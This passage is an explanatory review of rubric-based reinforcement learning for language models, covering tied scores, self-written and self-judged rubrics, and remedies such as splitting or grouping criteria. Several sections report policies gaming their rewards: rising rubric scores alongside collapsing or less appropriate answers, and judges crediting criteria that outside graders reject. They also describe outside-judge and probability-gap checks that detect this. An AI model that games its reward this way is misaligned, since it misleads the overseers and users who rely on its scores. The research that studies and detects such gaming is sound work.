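| 400 | 27% | 87% |
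| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

The policy's benchmark scores barely moved over the second half of this run. The late jump in ties is probably more than chance, but the evidence is from one checkpoint of one run. The share of unreadable rubrics also rose by 13 percentage points at that checkpoint. If an unreadable rubric gives every answer the same score, formatting failures caused part of the jump. They can't explain most of the earlier ties, because only 1% of rubrics were unreadable at step 600.

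In a separate run that used RACE itself, all eight answers got the same score in 24.5% of 32,653 groups. In 95.5% of those tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, and in only 2.2% did every answer score 0.2 or less. The researchers conclude that the answers tied because they all met every criterion. The figures don't quite establish this, because the judge gives one overall score, and eight answers at 0.9 could all lack the same storage tip.

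Scores in this run were also generally high. All eight answers scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of groups, which works out to about 69% of the groups without a tie. The tie rate was already 24.2% around step 50, and it was 22.4% around step 700. The paper attributes the ties to a policy that outgrows its rubrics, but many of these rubrics seem to have been too easy, or the small judge too lenient, almost from the beginning. RACE's adjustments may have kept the tie rate from rising later.

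Saturation is common even when the policy has no influence over the criteria. *RuACT* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with fixed rubrics from a dataset. In 35.7% of cases, all eight answers met a criterion, and in another 25.2% none did. The combined share stayed between about 59% and 61% at the checkpoints examined. Because saturation was this common with fixed rubrics, a high rate of it in a self-written loop isn't evidence that the model is lowering the standard.

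### How RACE responds to ties

RACE classifies each group of eight answers before using it. It counts a group as uninformative if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, or if at least 70% of the pairs of answers tie. These thresholds are starting values that the method adjusts during training. For each uninformative group, it compares the answers' wording directly and their meaning with a frozen model. If the answers are alike in both respects, the method ignores the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves a pair of answers for training the rubric writer. The policy learns only from the informative groups.

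The method switches to training the writer when the running average share of groups with high, nearly equal scores reaches about 40%. It switches back when the writer's average reward over the last five steps is barely higher than over the previous five.

This sorting doesn't distinguish a lowered standard from a standard the policy now meets. Eight good answers about the rice could use different words and mention different details, and RACE would treat the rubric as faulty for correctly scoring them the same. It would also skip eight answers that all repeat the same dangerous advice, because they would look alike.

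After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for a policy trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics. It beat EvoLM on all eight, but reasoning puzzles (BBH) and factual recall (PopQA) accounted for more than half of the total gain. The eight tests leave out AlpacaEval, the one open-ended test in EvoLM's set. RACE's rubrics also made the small judge more accurate on RewardBench 2 (49.2% against 46.0%), after 200 updates to the writer instead of 500.

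It is less clear that responding to ties produced the gain. With the sorting but fixed 50-step phases, the policy averaged 71.3, the same as EvoLM. With flexible phases but without filtering groups, it averaged 70.8. The two parts may help only when combined. But RACE also steers its phases towards target lengths of 25 and 12 steps, and the researchers didn't test a fixed schedule with those lengths. Fixed phases that were shorter and spent less time on rubrics might have done as well.

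### The old rubric picks the better answer

To train the writer, RACE needs a better and a worse answer from each saved group. The printed equation selects the lowest-scoring answer for both roles, which must be a mistake. According to the paper's algorithm, the better answer is the one that scored highest under the old rubric, and the worse answer is the one that scored lowest. A new rubric then earns

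reward = m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

where m is the better answer's lead under the new rubric and m_old is its lead under the old one.

Suppose the old rubric rewards reheating the rice. Seven answers say to reheat it and score 0.9, and one says to throw it out and scores 0.6. Of the 28 possible pairs, 21 (75%) tie, so RACE marks the group as a rubric failure. It saves a reheating answer as the better one, with a 0.3 lead.

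| New rubric | Reheating answer | Throwing-out answer | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Repeats it more strongly | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 | +1 |

When the old rubric scores the worse answer higher, the rubric writer learns to repeat that mistake with a wider margin. If all eight scores are identical, the old rubric doesn't rank the answers, and a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as better. Such cases seem rare, since only about 5% of the saved pairs examined were near-ties.

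EvoLM's assumption that newer answers are better is also unreliable, but it can at least contradict the old rubric, which RACE's labels can't do. RACE's higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 suggests that the old rubrics were right often enough for sharpening them to help on average. RACE's rubrics did worse than EvoLM's in only one of the six categories, Safety, where they scored 41.6% against 43.5%.

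### Criteria that cancel each other

A rubric can also fail to separate answers when its criteria are neither too easy nor too hard. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (October 2026) reruns DR Tulu's evolving rubrics on tasks such as recognising humour and sentiment. A frozen copy of the policy's base model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the rubrics in place of GPT-4.1 and also applied the criteria.

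For each video clip, the model writes three to five permanent criteria before training. Whenever the clip comes up again, the model reads eight new answers and proposes up to five more criteria, each a reward (+1) or a penalty (−1).

The two reversed criteria mentioned earlier come from a clip in which a speaker compares a packet of photons to a bullet, and the policy has to decide whether there is a punchline. The clip has no punchline, but the permanent criteria assume it has one. The model later added two better criteria, which reward arguing that the clip isn't humorous. It then copied both as penalties, although its instructions prohibited writing positive and negative versions of the same criterion.

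The rubric now had eight positive criteria, so each answer's score is its total points divided by eight.

| Answers | Two good criteria | Their copies | Other criteria | Score | Advantage | Advantage without the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.11 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.06 | +1.08 | −0.79 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.42 |
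| 8 | +2 | −2 | −1 | −0.125 | −2.16 | −0.16 |

(The paper uses the sample standard deviation, so these advantages are slightly smaller than the usual formula would give.)

The copies weaken the signal and also change which answers training encourages. Once the good criteria cancel, training encourages only answers 4 and 7, which earned half a point for partly meeting criteria that assume a joke. Without the copies, it would have favoured answers 1, 2 and 6. The paper adds that the cancelled criteria dilute the advantages by enlarging the denominator, but that shouldn't matter here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor.

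The method checks each criterion on its own, and each one does tell the answers apart, so the method can't detect the conflict between a criterion and its reversed copy. Adding up the contributions of each pair of criteria would reveal it, because those two always total zero.

The researchers don't report how often this happened, but the evolving rubrics had no clear advantage over fixed ones from the same model:

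| Test | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Evolving rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions (IntentQA) | 55.3 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Sentiment (MOSEI) | 64.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Humour (UR-FUNNY) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| User preferences (PrefEval) | 44.7 | 56.5 | 56.1 |

On the sentiment task, only about 30% to 36% of the variation in reward under either kind of rubric was between right and wrong answers. The rest was between answers that were equally right or equally wrong. The researchers suggest that answers of a few sentences contain little for evolving criteria to assess, so the result may not apply to long reports.

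### Splitting criteria that every answer meets

RuACT tries to restore the missing distinctions by splitting a saturated criterion into finer ones. An outside model proposes up to five "child" criteria from the question and the original "parent" criterion. The method keeps up to three that some of the eight answers meet and others don't. The parent and its children share the original weight w:

contribution = w × (0.5 × parent + 0.5 × average of children)

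The policy produced neither the parents nor the children, so this tests the remedy but doesn't show whether a model can apply it to its own rubrics.

In the paper's example, a user asks which muscles are involved in breathing out. All eight answers explain that the abdominal muscles contract to raise the pressure in the abdomen. The three child criteria each require an answer to explain what one of these muscles does. Two answers do so for the external oblique, four for the internal oblique and four for the transversus abdominis.

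Some of these new distinctions look like errors by the judge. Answer 3 says that the two obliques compress the abdominal cavity and the transversus raises the pressure, and answer 5 says almost exactly the same. Both name the muscles, which is what the user asked for, but answer 3 passes all three children and answer 5 fails all three.

The average results are better than this example suggests. *RuACT* compared rewards with a separate model's blind quality judgments on 300 groups of answers, counting a tied reward as half right.

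| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Parents only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching children | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled children | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled children separated the most answers but agreed least with the quality judgments, so separating answers is a poor goal on its own. Without the half-credit for ties, rewards based on the parents and on the matching children both seem to be right only about 62% of the time when they score two answers differently, so the new distinctions are roughly as accurate as the old ones.

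Even an accurate distinction may be too small to matter. Suppose all eight answers to the rice question meet the whole rubric, and RuACT splits the storage criterion, which has weight 1 out of 10. Its only child requires the words "within an hour", and four answers meet it. Those four score 1.0 and the others 0.95. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as when half the answers gave dangerous advice. Sharing the parent's weight limits a child's effect on the score, but when nothing else differs, GRPO scales that effect back up.

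Splitting also has to continue, because the policy learns to meet the children too. During training, the share of proposed children that every answer already met rose from 43% to 54%. RuACT's answers also grew longer than those from ordinary GRPO, which might be expected if finer criteria keep requiring more detail.

Still, splitting seems to help a little. Splitting alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on four medical and scientific benchmarks from 56.5 to 57.3. The full method reached 59.1, but it also teaches the policy to meet criteria that every answer fails. *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write scripts, tested revised criteria more directly. It continued training from the same checkpoints with either the original or the revised rubric, and GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on fixed measures. Scripts from training with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after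 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20.

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tighten criteria that every answer meets, loosen those that none meets, and score the same answers again under the new wording. Loosening a criterion deliberately lowers the standard, and it can restore a training signal by giving credit for partial progress. They also warn that new criteria may separate answers by length or format.

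These studies mostly rely on models to judge whether the new distinctions matter. A simple test would show people pairs of answers that tie under the parent criterion but not under its children. If people have no preference, the tie was correct, and the policy has nothing useful to learn from that criterion.

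## What happens when the same model also applies the criteria?

A model can improve by training on its own grades, though the best evidence for this comes from a study in which physicians wrote the criteria. There is less evidence that this works when the model also writes the rubrics. In one deliberately prolonged training run, the average reward peaked in the same round that ruined the model's answers. Detecting such a false gain requires a judge outside the training loop, and sometimes one that hasn't seen the rubric.

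Some mistakes by a self-judging policy do no harm. Suppose the policy marks four of its own answers to the rice question, two like A (throw it out) and two like B (reheat it). The correct scores are 0.9 and 0.2. If the policy wrongly decides that B tells the user not to eat the rice, B's score rises to 0.7, but A is still ahead and the advantages stay at +1 and −1. If it also credits B with explaining the toxin, B scores 1.0, the advantages swap, and training favours telling the user to reheat the rice.

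GRPO can tolerate some leniency, as long as the judge's mistakes don't change the ranking of the answers. Self-preference can distort a comparison between models, but it matters less here because every answer in the group comes from the same policy.

### From a fixed scale to a trained judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own answers out of five. They wrote the scale, which is the same for every prompt and adds a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They first trained the model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 example judgements, kept only if they ranked answers as people had. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one three times. They then trained it to favour the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest.

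GPT-4 compared the resulting models on 256 prompts. The second version won 55.5% of its comparisons with the first and lost 11.7%, while the third won 47.7% of its comparisons with the second and lost 12.5%. Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve, and the researchers think the model mainly learned to make better use of what it already knew. The process also relied on another model, Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

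This training rewarded good answers but not good judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the model a third role, comparing its own judgements, and trains it on the ones it prefers. Llama 3 8B wrote better answers as a result, and its judgements agreed more closely with those of people and GPT-4. The researchers also had to control the length of answers, which tend to grow when a model trains on AI feedback.

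A mathematical guarantee for self-rewarding exists, but it doesn't cover written criteria. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model, whose influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

reward = log π(answer | prompt)

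The model maximises this reward while staying close to its previous version. The ideal update makes each answer's new probability proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + β)

where β sets how far the model may move. Suppose the model recommends reheating the rice 60% of the time and throwing it out 40% of the time, and β is 1. Each round squares the odds, so the share for reheating rises to 69% and then to 84%. By the paper's definition, an update fails if the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of no more than one half. The model in this example succeeds by becoming more confident in bad advice.

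### Physicians' criteria, the policy's verdicts

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) used the model being trained as the judge but kept criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations, which have an average of 11 criteria each. The current version of the model judged whether each answer met each criterion, so the judge changed during training. GPT-4.1 then scored the final answers to the 1,000 questions in HealthBench Hard.

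| Policy | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen Qwen3-32B as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge, usual sampling | 0.486 |
| Trained with itself as judge, more random sampling | 0.500 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.462. Most of the gain came with the frozen judge. Letting the judge change with the policy added another 0.04 to 0.05 and removed the need for the 32 separate processors that the frozen judge used.

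Ye and colleagues suggest that the policy became a better judge as its answers grew longer, and so produced better rewards. The model's agreement with physicians rose even in the run with the frozen judge, from 0.670 to 0.675, on a measure where GPT-4.1 scores 0.709. That rise is small compared with the gain it is meant to explain. The self-judging policy also reached the length limit sooner, which may have helped it meet more criteria.

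When the untrained model graded its own answers to HealthBench Hard, it gave them 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi K2 gave the same answers 0.250, so general leniency probably explains more of the difference than self-preference does. Without scores from an outside grader, readers could not have told how much of the policy's improvement was real.

The expert criteria also seem to have mattered. Training on 4,000 synthetic examples with their own rubrics improved the policy, but less than training on the physicians' material. The two training sets differed in their questions as well as their criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how much the criteria alone contributed. The physicians' material also had an advantage because its questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions.

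Adding 1,000 GPT-4.1 verdicts to the training data raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.354 to 0.380 with Qwen3-32B as grader, but made the 32-billion-parameter policy worse. A weaker policy may need training in how to judge that a stronger one does not need.

The trained policy's answers became more complete and responded better to context, but they became less clear and concise, and their communication scores fell.

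### How Kimi K2's judge stayed tied to checkable tasks

Moonshot AI used self-judging in a much larger model, Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 compares pairs of its own answers using three sets of criteria. The core set expresses the company's values for its assistant, and a prescriptive set is meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set for specific kinds of instruction. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes the rubrics as predefined and lists clarity and relevance among the core criteria. K2 therefore didn't invent its standards during training, although it could "weigh them against its internal priors" when judging.

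Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot used public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with K2's attempts at tasks that have checkable results. If the judge preferred a program that fails its tests to one that passes, for example, the test results could presumably correct it. Moonshot argues that what the judge learns from these tasks carries over to judging subjective work such as creative writing.

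On 17 July 2025, K2 was the top open-source model on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. But this result reflects all of K2's training, so it can't show how much K2's judging of its own answers contributed, or whether practice on checkable tasks made it a better judge of prose. Sheng and colleagues left open a similar question about writing rubrics. Moonshot also penalised answers that exceeded a length limit set for each type of task, which would have kept K2 from raising its scores just by writing more.

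### A policy that writes the next round's rubrics

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the policy writes the criteria as well as the answers. For each prompt, it searches for relevant facts and common mistakes and turns them into about ten yes-or-no criteria. A judge marks the answers, and GRPO trains the policy on the share of criteria each answer meets. The improved policy then researches and writes new rubrics for the same 1,000 prompts.

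The paper doesn't name the judge that applies the rubrics during training, so its claim that the later rounds need no external model holds for writing the rubrics but may not hold for applying them. The search results also come from outside the model, and in the first round an existing research framework, DeerFlow, organised the searches. Before the first round, the 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to use the search tool by imitating Qwen3-32B.

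The researchers trained the same policy with rubrics from different writers. The table shows average scores on three tests of research and search (ResearchQA, DeepResearchBench and LocalSearchBench) and three multiple-choice tests (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU). The multiple-choice scores come from an answer key, so no judge could have inflated them.

| Rubric writer | Research and search | Multiple choice |
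|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The benchmarks' own criteria | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

After one round, the policy's own rubrics produced the highest multiple-choice average but almost no gain on research. Two more rounds brought the research gain to 1 point, compared with almost 3 points from a single round with GPT-5's rubrics. The average over all six tests was 61.2 after the third round, slightly below the 61.6 from one round with Gemini's rubrics. Each test used at most 400 questions, so differences of a point or two on any one test could be due to chance.

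Self-written rubrics thus did best on questions that don't need rubrics and worst on the open-ended work they are meant for. The paper suggests that the policy's own rubrics closely match the limits of its ability and so push it harder. The length of the rubrics could also explain the pattern. When the policy wrote 40 to 50 criteria for each prompt instead of 5 to 8, its averages were 50.6 on research and 69.0 on multiple choice, close to the results with GPT-5's rubrics. The trend wasn't smooth, since 15 to 25 criteria gave the worst research average, at 45.4. The paper gives two different averages for the length of GPT-5's rubrics, 24 criteria and 11, so it's hard to say how much longer they were than the policy's.

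Repeated rounds change both the policy and the rubrics. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained the starting model for one round with the third round's rubrics. It scored 49.7 on research and 72.4 on multiple choice, about the same as the policy that had gone through all three rounds. The rubrics therefore worked for a model that hadn't written them. But compared with training on the first round's rubrics, the research score was only a point higher and the multiple-choice score was no higher.

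The criteria did become more specific. The share of rubrics containing a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% in the first round to 41.7% in the second. One first-round rubric, on stroke prevention in a patient with an irregular heartbeat, mistakenly rewarded answers for recommending that warfarin overlap with a newer blood thinner, which conflicts with standard practice. The second-round rubric replaced this with dosing rules. The paper presents the case as self-correction without outside supervision, but the policy had searched again before writing the new rubric, so the correction may have come from a source it found.

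### When the reward rises and the work collapses

The researchers also continued the loop past their recommended stopping point, using a 30-billion-parameter model. They tracked the share of extreme scores, meaning 0 or at least 0.99.

| Round | Average reward | Research and search | Extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 19.5% |
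| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 24.9% |
| 5 | 0.19 | training collapsed | 76.7% |

In round 4 the policy wrote fluent answers that had little to do with the questions, and its reward was higher than ever. In round 5 all four answers in each group became nearly identical, and learning stopped.

This is the clearest false gain in a loop with self-written rubrics, but it doesn't show that the policy learned to write easy criteria. The researchers attribute the gain to the policy learning surface features that the judge rewards, such as format and keywords. The rubrics may also have become easier or less relevant to the questions. Scoring the round 3 answers with the round 4 rubrics, and vice versa, would help separate these explanations.

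The paper proposes an early warning. If Pₙ is the share of extreme scores in round n, training should stop when

Pₙ > max(0.15, 2Pₙ₋₁)

For the 30-billion-parameter model, the limit in round 3 is 0.15 and the share is 0.195, so the rule would have stopped training a round before the collapse. The paper says the rule also correctly stops a 14-billion-parameter model at round 3. But it reports that model's share as 0.026 in round 2 and 2.4 times that in round 3, or about 0.06, which is well below the limit, so the rule would not have stopped it. The rule also can't distinguish a rubric the policy has exploited from one it has honestly mastered.

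### Checking the verdicts with outside judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) test for false gains more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same criteria. Because the rubrics came from a public dataset, RubricHub, rather than from the model being trained, the study shows how rubric training can go wrong and how to test for it, but not how often training fails when a model writes its own rubrics.

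Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three outside judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points, and every outside judge rejects the same 4 points of those criteria, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits isolates what the policy is currently learning.

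With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. The training reward kept climbing while the outside judges' scores levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

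The training judges mostly made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Self-judging policies are often much smaller than these judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge before training. In 37% of its verdicts on medical answers, it passed a criterion that most of the outside judges rejected. This seems hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' study, in which Qwen3-32B succeeded as its own judge. The results may differ partly because Ye and colleagues checked each criterion separately, while Mahmoud and colleagues had the judge mark the whole rubric at once.

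Strong outside judges cost money, so the researchers also developed a check that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measure how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric)]

This average is per token, the unit of text a model writes. If the log-probability is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

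The gap correlated with the outside judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 across all four runs. With the weak training judge, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside scores, while the training reward gave no useful signal to stop. In a loop with self-written rubrics, though, a developer would have to calculate the gap with a fixed set of rubrics, or a change in the criteria could look like a change in the policy. A rubric written by the policy may also give it little new information, which would make the gap small from the start.

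### Judging without the rubric

Accurate verdicts can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves important things out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The three outside judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without the rubrics.

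On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or to claims whose truth the judge had to check. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met in the second group fell slightly.

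The original rice rubric has almost the same balance. Nine of its ten points are for things to include, and one is for staying within 50 words. An answer could give all the right advice, add 400 words, and falsely claim that freezing the rice first destroys the toxin. It would still score 0.9, even if the grader applied every criterion correctly.

The gap measure doesn't detect this problem. With the stronger judge, it kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The policy was learning to meet the rubrics' criteria, but those criteria didn't require enough.

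GPT-4.1's scores in Ye and colleagues' study have the same limitation. GPT-4.1 didn't rely on the policy's lenient verdicts, but it applied physicians' criteria of the same type as those used in training. By Mahmoud and colleagues' classification, about 76% of the weight in HealthBench also rewards including things. The fall in communication scores suggests that the self-judging policy got worse in some of the same ways.

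Judges without a rubric can be wrong too, and they may undervalue a long answer that a patient would find useful. Better evidence comes from criteria that the policy never trained on. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two such sets from HealthBench. One is specific to each question and measures what the paper calls coverage. The other measures appropriateness, using criteria that physicians agree matter most, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Ordinary rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

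The damage depends on the kind of work. Appropriateness fell less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and in writing it rose by 16 points. Two judges without rubrics preferred the trained model's writing almost every time, so a rising rubric score can also reflect a real improvement.

### Scoring related criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the loss to adding up points from separate criteria, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. Its remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

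In the rice rubric, one group could contain telling the user not to eat the rice and explaining the toxin, with 8 points awarded only if the answer does both. The storage tip and the word limit would form another group, with 2 points awarded only if both are met. An answer that explains the toxin, gives the tip and stays within 50 words, but never says whether to eat the rice, gets 0.5 when the criteria are added up separately and 0.2 under the grouped rubric. Answer A, which says to throw the rice out but omits the storage tip, falls only from 0.9 to 0.8.

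ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels its points. For the first group, the fault could be saying that freezing destroys the toxin. The results on medical questions, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
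| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the scoring method is part of the problem. Having a judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score works as well as ProRubric here and is simpler. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler alternatives recovered no more than 3.2.

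None of these methods restores appropriateness to its level before training. The untrained model gives cautious answers that meet few of the specific criteria, so making answers more complete may require some loss of appropriateness. But ProRubric still adds the groups together, which leaves an incentive to include more material. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Cutting answer length by 42% under the ordinary method barely helped, so length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss.

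Nobody seems to have tested ProRubric on rubrics that the policy itself wrote. Grouping can't add a criterion or a failure clause that the rubric's writer left out.

The paper's method of testing a rubric before training would be easier to adopt. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the score. Under the ordinary method, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, the first edit raised the score by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2. Before training on self-written rubrics, a developer could make the same edits and check how the scores change, with an outside model or a doctor choosing which advice to delete.
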